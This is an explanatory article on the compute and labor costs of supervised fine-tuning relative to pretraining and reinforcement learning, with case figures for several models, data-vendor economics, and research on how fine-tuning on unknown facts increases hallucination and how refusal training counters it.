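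The ratio of 740 therefore understates how small the data was. One pass through the examples is about 5.7 million tokens, 52,000 times less text than GPT-3's pretraining. Training for sixteen epochs reduces that factor to about 3,300, and padding reduces it further to about 720.

The finished InstructGPT started from a model trained in a separate two-epoch run. By the same calculation, that run would have taken roughly 0.6 or 0.7 petaflop/s-days, less than 1/5,000 of the compute used for pretraining.

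### From operations to hours

To convert operations into hours, we need to know how fast the processors work. *Olmo 3* reports that in the Allen Institute's pretraining runs, each GPU processed 7,700 tokens a second for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,960 for the 32-billion one.

Training the smaller model for two epochs on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, a larger collection than many hand-written ones, means processing 10 million tokens. At the speed above, one GPU would need about 22 minutes for this and about 24 years for the 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining. In practice, full fine-tuning of a model this size needs several GPUs to hold everything in memory, so the training itself might take a few minutes. Loading the model and testing the result could well take longer.

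The contrast is similar for a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek (2024) reports 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for teaching it to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for all post-training. If each stage used all 2,048 GPUs in the cluster, pretraining took about 54 days and post-training about 2.4 hours.

The 5,000 GPU-hours cover SFT and RL together, so SFT alone took less than that. DeepSeek doesn't count earlier research and trial runs. During post-training, V3 also learned to reason from a model in the company's R1 series, and the total presumably excludes the GPU-hours used to train that model. Even a large undercount would leave post-training tiny next to the 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining.

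Dividing GPU-hours by cluster size can underestimate how long an SFT run would take. The updates must run one after another because each starts from the parameters the last one produced. More GPUs speed up an update only if the batch contains enough text to share among them. Olmo 3 32B's pretraining batches held about 8 million tokens, while InstructGPT's SFT batches held eight examples, or at most about 16,000 tokens. InstructGPT's SFT run needed about 25,000 updates, so if each took one second (an invented figure), the run would last about seven hours even on an enormous cluster.

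### Nearly a million examples

OLMo 2 is a useful test because its SFT collection was about 70 times as large as InstructGPT's. The appendix to *mSFT* estimates the operations for each stage from published token counts and training settings. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the estimates are:

- pretraining: 1.16 × 10^24 FLOPs
- mid-training: 1.04 × 10^23
- SFT: 1.24 × 10^20
- preference training: 1.28 × 10^20
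- RL: 3.8 × 10^21

Pretraining took more than 9,000 times as many operations as SFT, a much wider gap than InstructGPT's, even though the SFT dataset was larger. The SFT figure corresponds to about 650 million tokens over two epochs, or some 370 per example. Leaving out padding, this is seven times as much text as InstructGPT's SFT run processed. But pretraining had grown about twentyfold, to more than 6 trillion tokens, and the OLMo 2 estimate includes no padding. For the 7-billion-parameter version, which had less pretraining text, the ratio was about 5,500.

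SFT takes very little compute at this scale. The largest of the Allen Institute's small-scale experiments on Olmo 3's pretraining data trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. By the rule, one such experiment takes 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, nearly five times as many as the whole SFT run for OLMo 2 32B.

A developer can make SFT appear to need very little compute, though, by doing much of the same work in an earlier stage. The instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture came to more than nine times the text in OLMo 2 32B's SFT run, but it is counted as part of making the base model.

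### Long reasoning narrows the gap

The gap began to close when developers added replies with long reasoning. OLMo 2's average example was under 400 tokens, while a model that works through a hard problem step by step can write thousands of tokens before it answers. Other models write almost all of these replies, so labelers' typing speed doesn't limit how much of this text a developer can collect.

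With ordinary replies, the ratio of pretraining text to fine-tuning text is still roughly what it used to be. The instruction stage of Olmo Hybrid 7B used more than 2 million examples, totaling 3.4 billion tokens, compared with 6 trillion tokens in pretraining. Even if the run went through those 3.4 billion tokens twice, pretraining used almost 900 times as much text. But Merrill and colleagues first gave the model a separate SFT stage on long reasoning, where they repeated some newly added examples three times to increase the number of tokens.

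To choose a learning rate for Olmo 3 32B's reasoning stage, the developers ran SFT four times in parallel, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours. One run took about 9,200 GPU-hours, and all four took about 36,900. At the model's pretraining speed, a single run would have processed about 65 billion tokens. The true number is probably lower, because longer texts slow training down, but it could still be many times OLMo 2's 650 million.

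According to *Olmo 3*, the main pretraining phase took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours in total. That is only 106 times as many as one SFT run used, or 26 times as many as the whole search. The gap is narrower in calendar time. About 56 days passed between the start of pretraining and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Post-training took about nine of those days, and SFT accounted for two, including 12 hours for testing and merging checkpoints.

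One Olmo 3 SFT run would have taken about nine hours on all 1,024 GPUs. The developers instead split the cluster among four simultaneous runs, which took longer but let them find out which learning rate worked best.

Raj and colleagues report that SFT for Evon v3.3, from October 2026, took about 17,200 GPU-hours, or 67 hours if all 256 of their GPUs worked throughout. That is about half the computing used earlier for their own continued pretraining, which took about 35,100 GPU-hours and was mostly meant to improve the model's Indian languages.

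That comparison leaves out the largest cost, because Evon's SFT started from NVIDIA's finished base model, Nemotron 3 Nano, for which Merrill and colleagues list 25 trillion training tokens. At the speeds Raj and colleagues measured during SFT, 17,200 GPU-hours would be enough for roughly 460 billion tokens, so NVIDIA's pretraining used perhaps 55 times as much text as Evon's SFT. This ratio is a rough estimate, but it is far below OLMo 2's 9,000.

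Evon's final SFT collection has about 15.2 million conversations, averaging about 6,000 tokens each. The team packed them together with almost no padding. They estimate from a small sample that 18.2% of the tokens counted toward the loss, or about 15 billion in the run they selected. InstructGPT's labelers wrote about 1/24,000 as much reply text. Most of Evon's English data came from NVIDIA's public collections, and its Indian-language data includes many translations of that English data. No team of labelers could write as much as Evon used, so a developer who sticks to hand-written replies will still have a short run.

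The table lists the published figures, except that the Olmo 3 GPU-hours are calculated from the reported days and GPU counts. The units differ between rows, so only the ratios are comparable.

| Model and unit | Pretraining | SFT | RL | All post-training | Pretraining ÷ SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B, petaflop/s-days | 3,640 (GPT-3) | 4.9 | 60, including added pretraining text | Not given | 740 |
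| DeepSeek-V3, GPU-hours | 2,664,000 | Not separate | Not separate | 5,000 | More than 530 |
| OLMo 2 32B, FLOPs | 1.16 × 10^24 | 1.24 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^21 | 4.07 × 10^21 | 9,400 |
| Olmo 3 32B, GPU-hours | 977,000 | 9,200 for one run, 36,900 for four | 113,000 for a later extension alone | Not given | 106, or 26 for all four runs |
| Evon v3.3, GPU-hours | 35,100, continued pretraining only | 17,200 | 763 | 18,000 | 2, or about 55 with NVIDIA's pretraining |

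### Runs that never reach the finished model

Most of these figures describe only the runs that led to the released model. Developers usually need several attempts to find good settings, and some runs fail.

Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates for InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter SFT model and also searched for the best number of epochs. If all five runs went the full 16 epochs, together they used five times the reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days.

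For comparison, the team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, with two runs on each and about a million examples per run. The main SFT run processed about 204,000 examples, counting every repeat, so each comparison run processed about five times as many. If the rows were the same length, the four comparison runs would have used about 20 times as much compute as the SFT run. Adding the learning-rate search would bring the total to at least 25 times the SFT run's compute.

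Even so, 25 SFT runs would take only about 3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. Ouyang and colleagues call the cost of their method, including experimental runs and data collection, modest compared with pretraining. This estimate supports the compute part of that claim.

Raj and colleagues' total for SFT covers what they call the "retained" curriculum. It excludes discarded runs, retries and tests, as well as the computing used for translation when making the training data. They threw away one SFT continuation because of an error in how they had split the data, then rebuilt the collection. During the first pass through the rebuilt data, a measure of how evenly work was spread across the model's parts got worse, so they started the second pass from an earlier checkpoint. That pass ran for 2,665 updates, but they chose the version from update 2,400 for RL.

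Checking the results also takes more computing with reasoning models, because every test question may need a long answer. The Olmo 3 developers say checkpoint evaluation took a larger share of their computing during post-training than before it. They also say the theory of post-training is less developed, especially for RL, so they had to run several experiments to find good settings. The 56 days include very little research, because the team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion one.

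SFT used to need so little compute that this was a good argument for doing more of it. *mSFT* uses the same argument to justify its search for separate stopping points, which took 63% more operations on average than ordinary SFT. The increase is negligible for a run like OLMo 2's, but for Olmo 3 32B it would mean about 5,800 more GPU-hours per run, so a developer might want to try the method on a smaller model first.

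### The share that goes to reinforcement learning

Reports often give one figure for all post-training, which can be much higher than the cost of SFT alone. In the OLMo 2 32B estimates, SFT accounts for only 3% of the post-training cost, while RL accounts for 94%. RL costs more because the model has to write its own practice answers, and it made 10 million attempts in OLMo 2's run. An SFT run is limited by its fixed collection of replies, but an RL run can keep producing new text for as long as the developer is willing to pay.

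All of OLMo 2 32B's post-training took an estimated 0.32% of its total compute. The RL part of that estimate may be too low, because the formula seems to count the text of only one attempt per update, although each update draws on a group of 16. Counting all 16 would raise RL to about 0.7% of the total.

InstructGPT's RL figure is also misleading because it includes a lot of compute that was not for RL in the usual sense. The final model took 60 petaflop/s-days, 12 times the SFT run. To keep the model from losing other skills, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the run, with eight pretraining examples for each of about 256,000 RL attempts. If every example filled the 2,048-token window, the added text would account for about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, and the RL itself would have used perhaps twice as much compute as SFT.

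By the time of Olmo 3, RL used a large amount of compute. The final RL runs for the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days, including at least one day lost to technical problems. After releasing the model, the developers continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1. That extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, which is 12 times the compute of one SFT run and nearly 12% of the compute of the main pretraining phase.

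RL looks larger when measured in GPU-hours than in operations. A model writes its attempts one token at a time, and the processors spend much of that time waiting for data instead of calculating. But someone renting the GPUs pays the same hourly rate whether the processors are calculating or waiting.

Evon's developers, by contrast, used far more compute for SFT than for RL. Their released RL run took 763 GPU-hours, less than a twentieth of what they used for SFT, and stopped after 40 updates. Even this short run raised the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 49 to 85, mostly because the model learned to put its final answer in the format the test required. Developers choose how much SFT and RL to do. These recent figures all come from developers who release their models' weights, and the proportions at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may be very different.

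## What the written replies cost

Fine-tuning a model on 10,000 hand-written replies may cost only a few dollars in computing, but paying people to write the replies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### A budget for 10,000 replies

The cost of the writing is the number of replies, times the hours each one takes, times the hourly rate. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 replies that take an hour each and pays writers $50 an hour, which is not an extreme case. The writing would cost $500,000. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours for all of V3's post-training, which comes to $10,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The writing would cost 50 times as much, even though DeepSeek's total includes reinforcement learning.

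The writers' pay is only part of the bill. Someone has to review the replies, some of them won't be good enough, and the data company that organizes the work keeps a share of what the developer pays. The full budget looks like this:

total cost = N × (w + v) ÷ [(1 − f) × (1 − m)]

N is the number of accepted replies, w is the pay for writing one reply, and v is the pay for reviewing it. Reviewers reject a fraction f of the replies, and the data company keeps a fraction m of the developer's payment.

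Suppose a reviewer also earns $50 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each reply, which adds $12.50 per reply. If reviewers reject one reply in five, and writers still get paid for rejected replies, the developer must pay for 12,500 replies to get 10,000. Wages now come to about $781,000. If the data company keeps a third of the price, the developer pays about $1.17 million, or $117 per accepted reply.

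A gross margin of a third is realistic for at least one large supplier. Mercor pays its contractors about two thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese news article on the company's finances. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% in 2027. At a 46% margin, the same wages would put the price at about $1.45 million.

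The time per reply is much harder to guess, because it depends on what the developer orders. InstructGPT's labelers wrote an average of only 28 words in reply to their own prompts. If each of the 12,725 training examples took ten minutes at $20 an hour, both guesses, the writing cost about $42,000, or $3.33 per example. The true figure may be lower, since the team made several examples from each few-shot instruction. Katya wrote much larger packages for Mercor, each with a prompt, a reply and a checklist. At four hours each and $50 an hour, one package would cost $200, about 60 times as much as an InstructGPT example.

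Even InstructGPT's short replies probably cost more than the computing. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026), a study of how benchmarks should weight their questions, estimates the price of computing on rented A100 GPUs at about $3.4 × 10^-18 per operation. At that price, the 4.9 petaflop/s-days of the largest InstructGPT's SFT run would cost about $1,400. OpenAI presumably paid more per operation in 2022, but the price would have had to be about 30 times as high for the computing to cost as much as the guess for the writing.

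### From one reply to a whole pretraining set

Writing a single reply costs far more than training on it. Suppose a prompt and reply total 500 tokens, and the developer trains on them twice with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 2.2 × 10^14 operations. At the speed DeepSeek reached in pretraining, one GPU would need about 0.65 seconds. At $2 an hour, that costs less than a twentieth of a cent, while the reply cost $50 before review.

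Training on all 10,000 replies would take 1.8 GPU-hours and cost less than $4. DeepSeek's $10,000 therefore paid for far more training than this collection needs. A real run would lose some time to loading the model, padding and small batches, but even if it were a hundred times less efficient, the computing would cost less than $400.

At $50 for 500 tokens, or ten cents a token, commissioning DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text would cost about $1.5 trillion. The computing for that stage cost about $5.3 million at $2 a GPU-hour. No developer could pay people to write that much, so developers collect existing text instead. Writing would cost far more than computing in both stages, but a developer normally has to pay for it only in SFT.

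Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, made a similar calculation for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, or about 0.16 cents a token, a sixtieth of the price above. Even at that rate, paying people to write the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek-V3's training text would cost about $24 billion, more than 4,000 times as much as its pretraining compute. This ratio is above their range because V3 uses few parameters for each token and so needs little computing per word.

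Their title says "should" because they argue that developers ought to compensate the people whose text they use. They don't claim that developers currently spend this money. They assume a very low wage and a writing speed that leaves no time for research, so their figure is probably too low for the cost of having everything written again. But a fair payment for existing text could be far below that cost, because its writers wrote it for other reasons, many have already earned money from it, and they can license the same page to several developers.

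### What the work pays in late 2026

The $50 rate in the example is well below what recruiters now offer many experts. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. A few people earn $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The broadest collection of rates is *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from data companies' public listings. On December 4, 2026, it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate.

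| Kind of work | Dollars an hour | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | Up to 400 | Recruiters' advertisements, October 2026 (PYMNTS) |
| Condensed matter physicists | 170 | Same |
| Software engineers | Up to 120 | Same |
| Mathematics and science | 90 | Median advertised rate for US residents, November to December 2026 (AITraining.jobs) |
| Medicine and nursing | 37 to 180 | Median advertised rates at the lowest- and highest-paying companies, all countries (AITraining.jobs) |
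| Finance and accounting | 18 to 180 | Same |
| Law | 20 to 141 | Same |
| Software and IT | 30 to 110 | Same |
| Copywriting | From 45 | The advertisement that Katya answered (Dzieza) |
| Tagging videos | 21, then 16 | Pay on one project in late 2025 (Dzieza) |

Most of these are advertised rates, and people may receive less. The listings also mix several jobs. A physicist who answers one may write replies, rank a model's answers or grade someone else's checklist, so there is no separate market rate for writing ideal replies.

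For US residents, the best-paying data company typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance combined, the median advertised pay is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some of this gap must reflect seniority, since a category that broad can include both a surgeon and a bookkeeper. A developer comparing quotes should ask who will do the writing and how much of the price the writers will receive.

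If the example project needed attorneys at $400 an hour for both writing and review, its cost would rise from $1.17 million to about $9.4 million. With writers and reviewers paid $16 an hour, it would cost about $375,000, still nearly 100,000 times the $4 cost of computing.

Even at a high hourly rate, income from this work is unreliable, because projects start and stop without warning. Katya was saving for a deposit on an apartment when her first project stopped, two days after she started. A supervisor cancelled it a few days later. On a later project, she had to do everything she had done before and also find prompts that the model would fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed described the same trend of harder tasks, shorter deadlines and falling pay.

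About 5,000 people were labeling Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project early. It then invited them to a new project at $16 an hour, which turned out to be the same job. Workers also spend unpaid hours waiting for tasks.

Mercor's own totals suggest that most of its contractors don't work full time at expert rates. The Star's figures of $4 million a day for 30,000 contractors average $133 each, or about three hours' pay at Katya's advertised rate of $45 an hour. Pay varies widely, and Mercor says the daily total is more than $4 million, but multiplying an advertised rate by a 40-hour week would still badly overstate what a typical contractor earns.

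### What the data companies earn

Developers rarely publish what they spend on human data, so the best evidence comes from their suppliers. Mercor, one such supplier, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gross revenue includes what Mercor pays its contractors, so it is a good measure of what customers spend but not of what Mercor keeps.

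Revenue has continued to grow since then. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue reached $3 billion by the end of October 2026. (Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a growing company it is higher than the actual yearly total.) The Information reported that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion a year in revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge AI's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025.

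The figures for these four companies add up to about $7.4 billion a year, although they cover different periods and Scale AI's is a forecast. Will DePue's *A Stargate for Data*, an essay arguing for much more spending on data, puts the total for all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding AI developers' own work. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) gives a higher figure of over $10 billion for 2025, mostly from about five companies, but warns that there are no good statistics and that the number comes from rough estimates by investors and insiders. Developers' internal work may account for some of the difference. Spending of this order seems likely, but nobody outside the industry can estimate it more precisely.

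No one publishes how much of the money pays for ideal replies. The same companies also sell rankings of model outputs, grading checklists and tasks for reinforcement learning. DePue describes a market moving towards expert workflows and live software environments where a model can practice. 茄子 reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs such environments, in July 2026. Written replies therefore probably account for a shrinking share of the money, even if the amount spent on them is growing.

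Written replies may not have been the largest expense in earlier projects either. If a reply took an hour to write and both jobs paid the same hourly rate, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 cost more than its 27,540 written replies as long as comparisons averaged more than about 71 seconds. Reading two answers carefully can easily take that long.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

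Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data already cost more than training compute in 2024. They added up the estimated revenues of major data companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the computing costs of the final training runs for leading models of that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The data total was about 3.1 times the compute total.

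They support this with two smaller cases. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 samples for its reinforcement learning. At $100 per sample, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same price, those examples would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. Even if $100 is ten times too high, the data would still cost about three times as much as the computing in the first case and 17 times as much in the second.

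The $100 price is reasonable for an hour of expert work and close to the $117 in the example budget. But it is an assumption about what human labeling would cost, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that MiniMax's samples could have come from another model. Both cases also concern problems for reinforcement learning rather than written replies. The computing costs are for training an existing model further, so they leave out the cost of pretraining it.

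A more serious problem with the industry comparison is that its two sides cover different activities. A data company's revenue includes payment for work on experiments, on abandoned projects and for customers whose models aren't on the list. Zhu and Kang say they count computing only for the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

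OpenAI's $5 billion alone was nearly six times Scale AI's revenue that year. If other developers also spent a tenth of their research compute on final runs, counting all of their research compute would lower the ratio from 3.1 to about 0.3. That estimate is rough because the one-tenth figure comes from one company in one year, but human data would have to cost several times what Zhu and Kang estimate to exceed the cost of all research compute.

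Their figures for growth are also doubtful. They report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, largely because of Mercor, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. But Sacra puts Mercor's annualized revenue at only $34.6 million at the end of 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale AI, so Mercor can't have caused an 88-fold increase in the industry's total. Perhaps the figure averages the growth rates of individual companies, in which case it is a poor measure of how much more customers were spending.

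Since then, spending on data has grown quickly, which makes the argument stronger than it was in 2024. DePue predicts that this spending will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, but he also expects trillions of dollars of spending on compute, so data would still be the smaller expense.

The share of a project's budget that goes to written replies depends on whether the developer has to pay for pretraining. Someone who downloads a free base model and buys 10,000 replies will spend nearly the whole budget on people. A developer that pretrains its own model has a much larger computing bill. At $117 each, about 45,000 replies would cost as much as the computing for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining run. That is more replies than Meta bought for Llama 2, but a large developer could order that many today. The number would be higher if the computing bill included experiments and failed runs.

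### The price of a synthetic reply

Model-written replies cost so little that they change the whole budget. Haupt and colleagues estimated that replacing the 500,000 mathematics examples available for EvoLM, a family of small research models, would cost about $0.0002 per example, or $100 in total. They assumed that each example has a 50-token problem and a 200-token solution, and that Llama 3.1 405B writes them at Amazon's price of $2.40 per million tokens.

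Their formula seems to underestimate the total. It adds 0.75 of the problem's cost to 0.25 of the solution's cost, although the developer would pay for all the tokens. At a flat $2.40 per million tokens, a 250-token example costs $0.0006, and all 500,000 examples cost $300. The correction hardly matters next to the cost of human work. If people needed only five minutes per example at $50 an hour, 500,000 examples would cost about $2.1 million, not counting review or the data company's share.

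The $300 covers generating the text once, but not finding good problems, discarding wrong solutions or checking the rest. A program can check solutions cheaply in mathematics, where the final answer is often a number. If people spent even one minute on each example at $50 an hour, checking would cost more than $400,000, so a developer that wants human-checked replies would need to budget far more than $300.

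Long replies cost more too. Generating the roughly 91 billion tokens in Evon v3.3's SFT collection at $2.40 per million would cost about $220,000, while the 17,200 GPU-hours of training would cost about $34,000 at $2 an hour. The text can therefore cost more than the training even when a model writes all of it. Evon's developers didn't pay $220,000 for the text, since much of it came from public collections.

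The price of replies also affects which kind of training looks worthwhile. Haupt and colleagues compared the cost of raising EvoLM's scores through more pretraining, more SFT examples or more reinforcement learning. SFT was the cheapest way to improve scores on about half of the benchmark questions, reinforcement learning on about a third, and pretraining on only 14%. They priced an SFT example at $0.0002. A human-written example at $50 would cost 250,000 times as much, and SFT would then almost certainly be the cheapest option on very few questions.

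## What goes wrong and how it shows

Even a true, well-written and expensive reply can make the model worse. SFT trains the model to reproduce a reply whether or not the model has the knowledge behind it, and the loss doesn't measure abilities that the replies don't use. Many of the resulting faults never appear in the training figures, so developers have to look for them in the model's output.

### Facts the model never learned

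OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk that SFT can teach a model to make things up even when every training reply is correct. According to The Decoder, he described the base model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from it.

Suppose one training prompt asks for the genre of Star Wars and the reply is "Sci-Fi". The base model already has this fact, so it learns to give answers it has. Another prompt asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off movie, and the reply is "Solo". If the base model lacks this fact, the gradient step still makes it more likely to state a title confidently, and the habit of giving a plausible answer carries over to other questions. Careful labelers can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has.

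Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't already know can teach it to make things up. The model might just memorize each answer, which is harmless but of little use, since developers want it to handle new questions. If it generalizes instead, it may learn to give an answer whether or not it knows one. Replies from a stronger model carry the same risk, and they may also teach the student to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

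Two readers of Goldberg's essay raised good objections. One pointed out that InstructGPT's SFT models made things up less often than plain GPT-3, and even less often than the models after RL. But that comparison covers tasks such as summarizing, where making things up means adding information that isn't in the supplied text, whereas Schulman was talking about questions that the model answers from memory. The other reader noted that SFT usually updates all the parameters, so the model might simply learn the new fact, as it does in pretraining.

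### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) They checked which short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", Google's PaLM 2-S base model could already answer. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. They classed 36% of the facts as unknown.

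They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the resulting models on questions whose answers weren't in the training data. The models therefore had to rely on what they had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the team stopped training at the best score on separate development questions, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and they did clear harm. A simple formula fitted the results well:

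accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training data, though less steeply.

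In the most extreme run, the model was trained only on facts it didn't already know. By the end, it got 55.8% of its best-known facts right, compared with 98.4% for a model trained only on best-known facts. So a model can learn new facts through SFT, but it loses old ones as it does.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on three Qwen and Llama models, and confirms the effect but disputes the cause. The smallest model was trained on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. The drop began after one or two epochs, so a short run isn't reliable protection.

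The team tested whether a habit of guessing was the cause by teaching the model the countries of invented places. If guessing were the cause, any unfamiliar fact should do similar damage. Some places had names that resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4. Names that were partly city-like and partly code fell in between.

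Their explanation is interference. Similar names have similar representations inside the model, so a change to one also affects the others. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may also place Milan there. In their mathematical account, the effect on an old fact is roughly the learning rate, times a term for the new answer, times the overlap between the two names' representations.

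This convincingly explains why models lose facts they had. But Schulman's claim was also about questions the model could never answer, and Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for that part in *Stick to What You Know*. They split 3,468 volunteer-written replies from OpenAssistant into separate claims and found that a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters could not consistently recall about a fifth of the factual ones.

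They then made three versions of the data, keeping the same prompts and the same 302 refusals but varying the share of known claims in the other replies. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Factual claims known to the base model | Biographies refused | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 51.8% |
| Half | 13 | 39.5% |
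| None | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals, so the two trained on unknown claims seem to have learned from those claims to answer even when they don't know, as Schulman predicted. The damage was nearly as great when half the claims were unknown as when all of them were, so removing a few of the worst replies may not help much. The experiment used only one base model and one collection, and the replies with only unknown claims were also somewhat less detailed. Both mechanisms are probably at work, with interference damaging old facts and imitation encouraging guesses.

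You can easily spot when a model is guessing by asking it the same obscure question several times. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy asks an older model, Falcon 7B, about "Orson Kovats", a made-up name. It describes him first as a science fiction writer, then a character in a 1950s television show, then a minor league baseball player.

### Writing "I don't know" replies

The obvious remedy is to find out what the model knows and write replies to match. Karpathy describes how Meta did this for Llama 3:

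1. Take a paragraph from a document in the training data and have a language model write factual questions about it, with answers.
2. Put each question to the model being trained, several times.
3. Have another model compare its answers with the correct one.
4. If the answers are wrong, add the question to the SFT data with a reply such as "I'm sorry, I don't know."

Karpathy demonstrates the method on Mistral 7B with questions about the ice hockey player Dominik Hašek. The model names his team correctly three times out of three but keeps giving the wrong number of Stanley Cups he won, so only the second question needs a refusal. Karpathy suggests that the model already has some internal signal of uncertainty, and that refusal examples connect this signal to the words "I don't know".

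Gekhman and colleagues tried a version of this on the training set in which the model didn't know half the answers, replacing each of those answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Training for 50 epochs no longer lowered the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

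A long reply may contain nine claims that are within the model's knowledge and one that isn't, and replacing the whole reply with a refusal would lose the nine. Becker and colleagues therefore check each claim separately. A second model writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get an answer that matches it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the reply without the claims that failed, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

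In the biography test, this raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2%. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, because the model now refused 252 of the 500 requests. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly creative writing requests that didn't require factual knowledge. Training on the base model's own unchecked answers, which takes less work and is also meant to keep the model within its knowledge, brought no improvement.

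This trade is probably worth making for a medical assistant but not for a brainstorming tool. Filtering can also remove too many examples. Gekhman and colleagues got their best overall accuracy by training on facts the model got right only some of the time, and lower accuracy by training on facts it always got right.

Schulman thought SFT could teach a model the words for expressing doubt, but that the model would need RL to learn when to use them. *TruthRL* follows this approach with a reward that penalizes false answers but not "I don't know". A developer can also train the model to search the web when it is unsure, instead of guessing or refusing to answer.

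### Questions unlike the training prompts

InstructGPT also invented its answer about eating socks after meditation, though it surely had enough general knowledge to reject the question. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it lacked training on false premises. Plain GPT-3 accepted the premise too, and wrote that eating socks gives you a taste of enlightenment. So SFT probably didn't cause this fault, but the examples didn't include what was needed to remove it.

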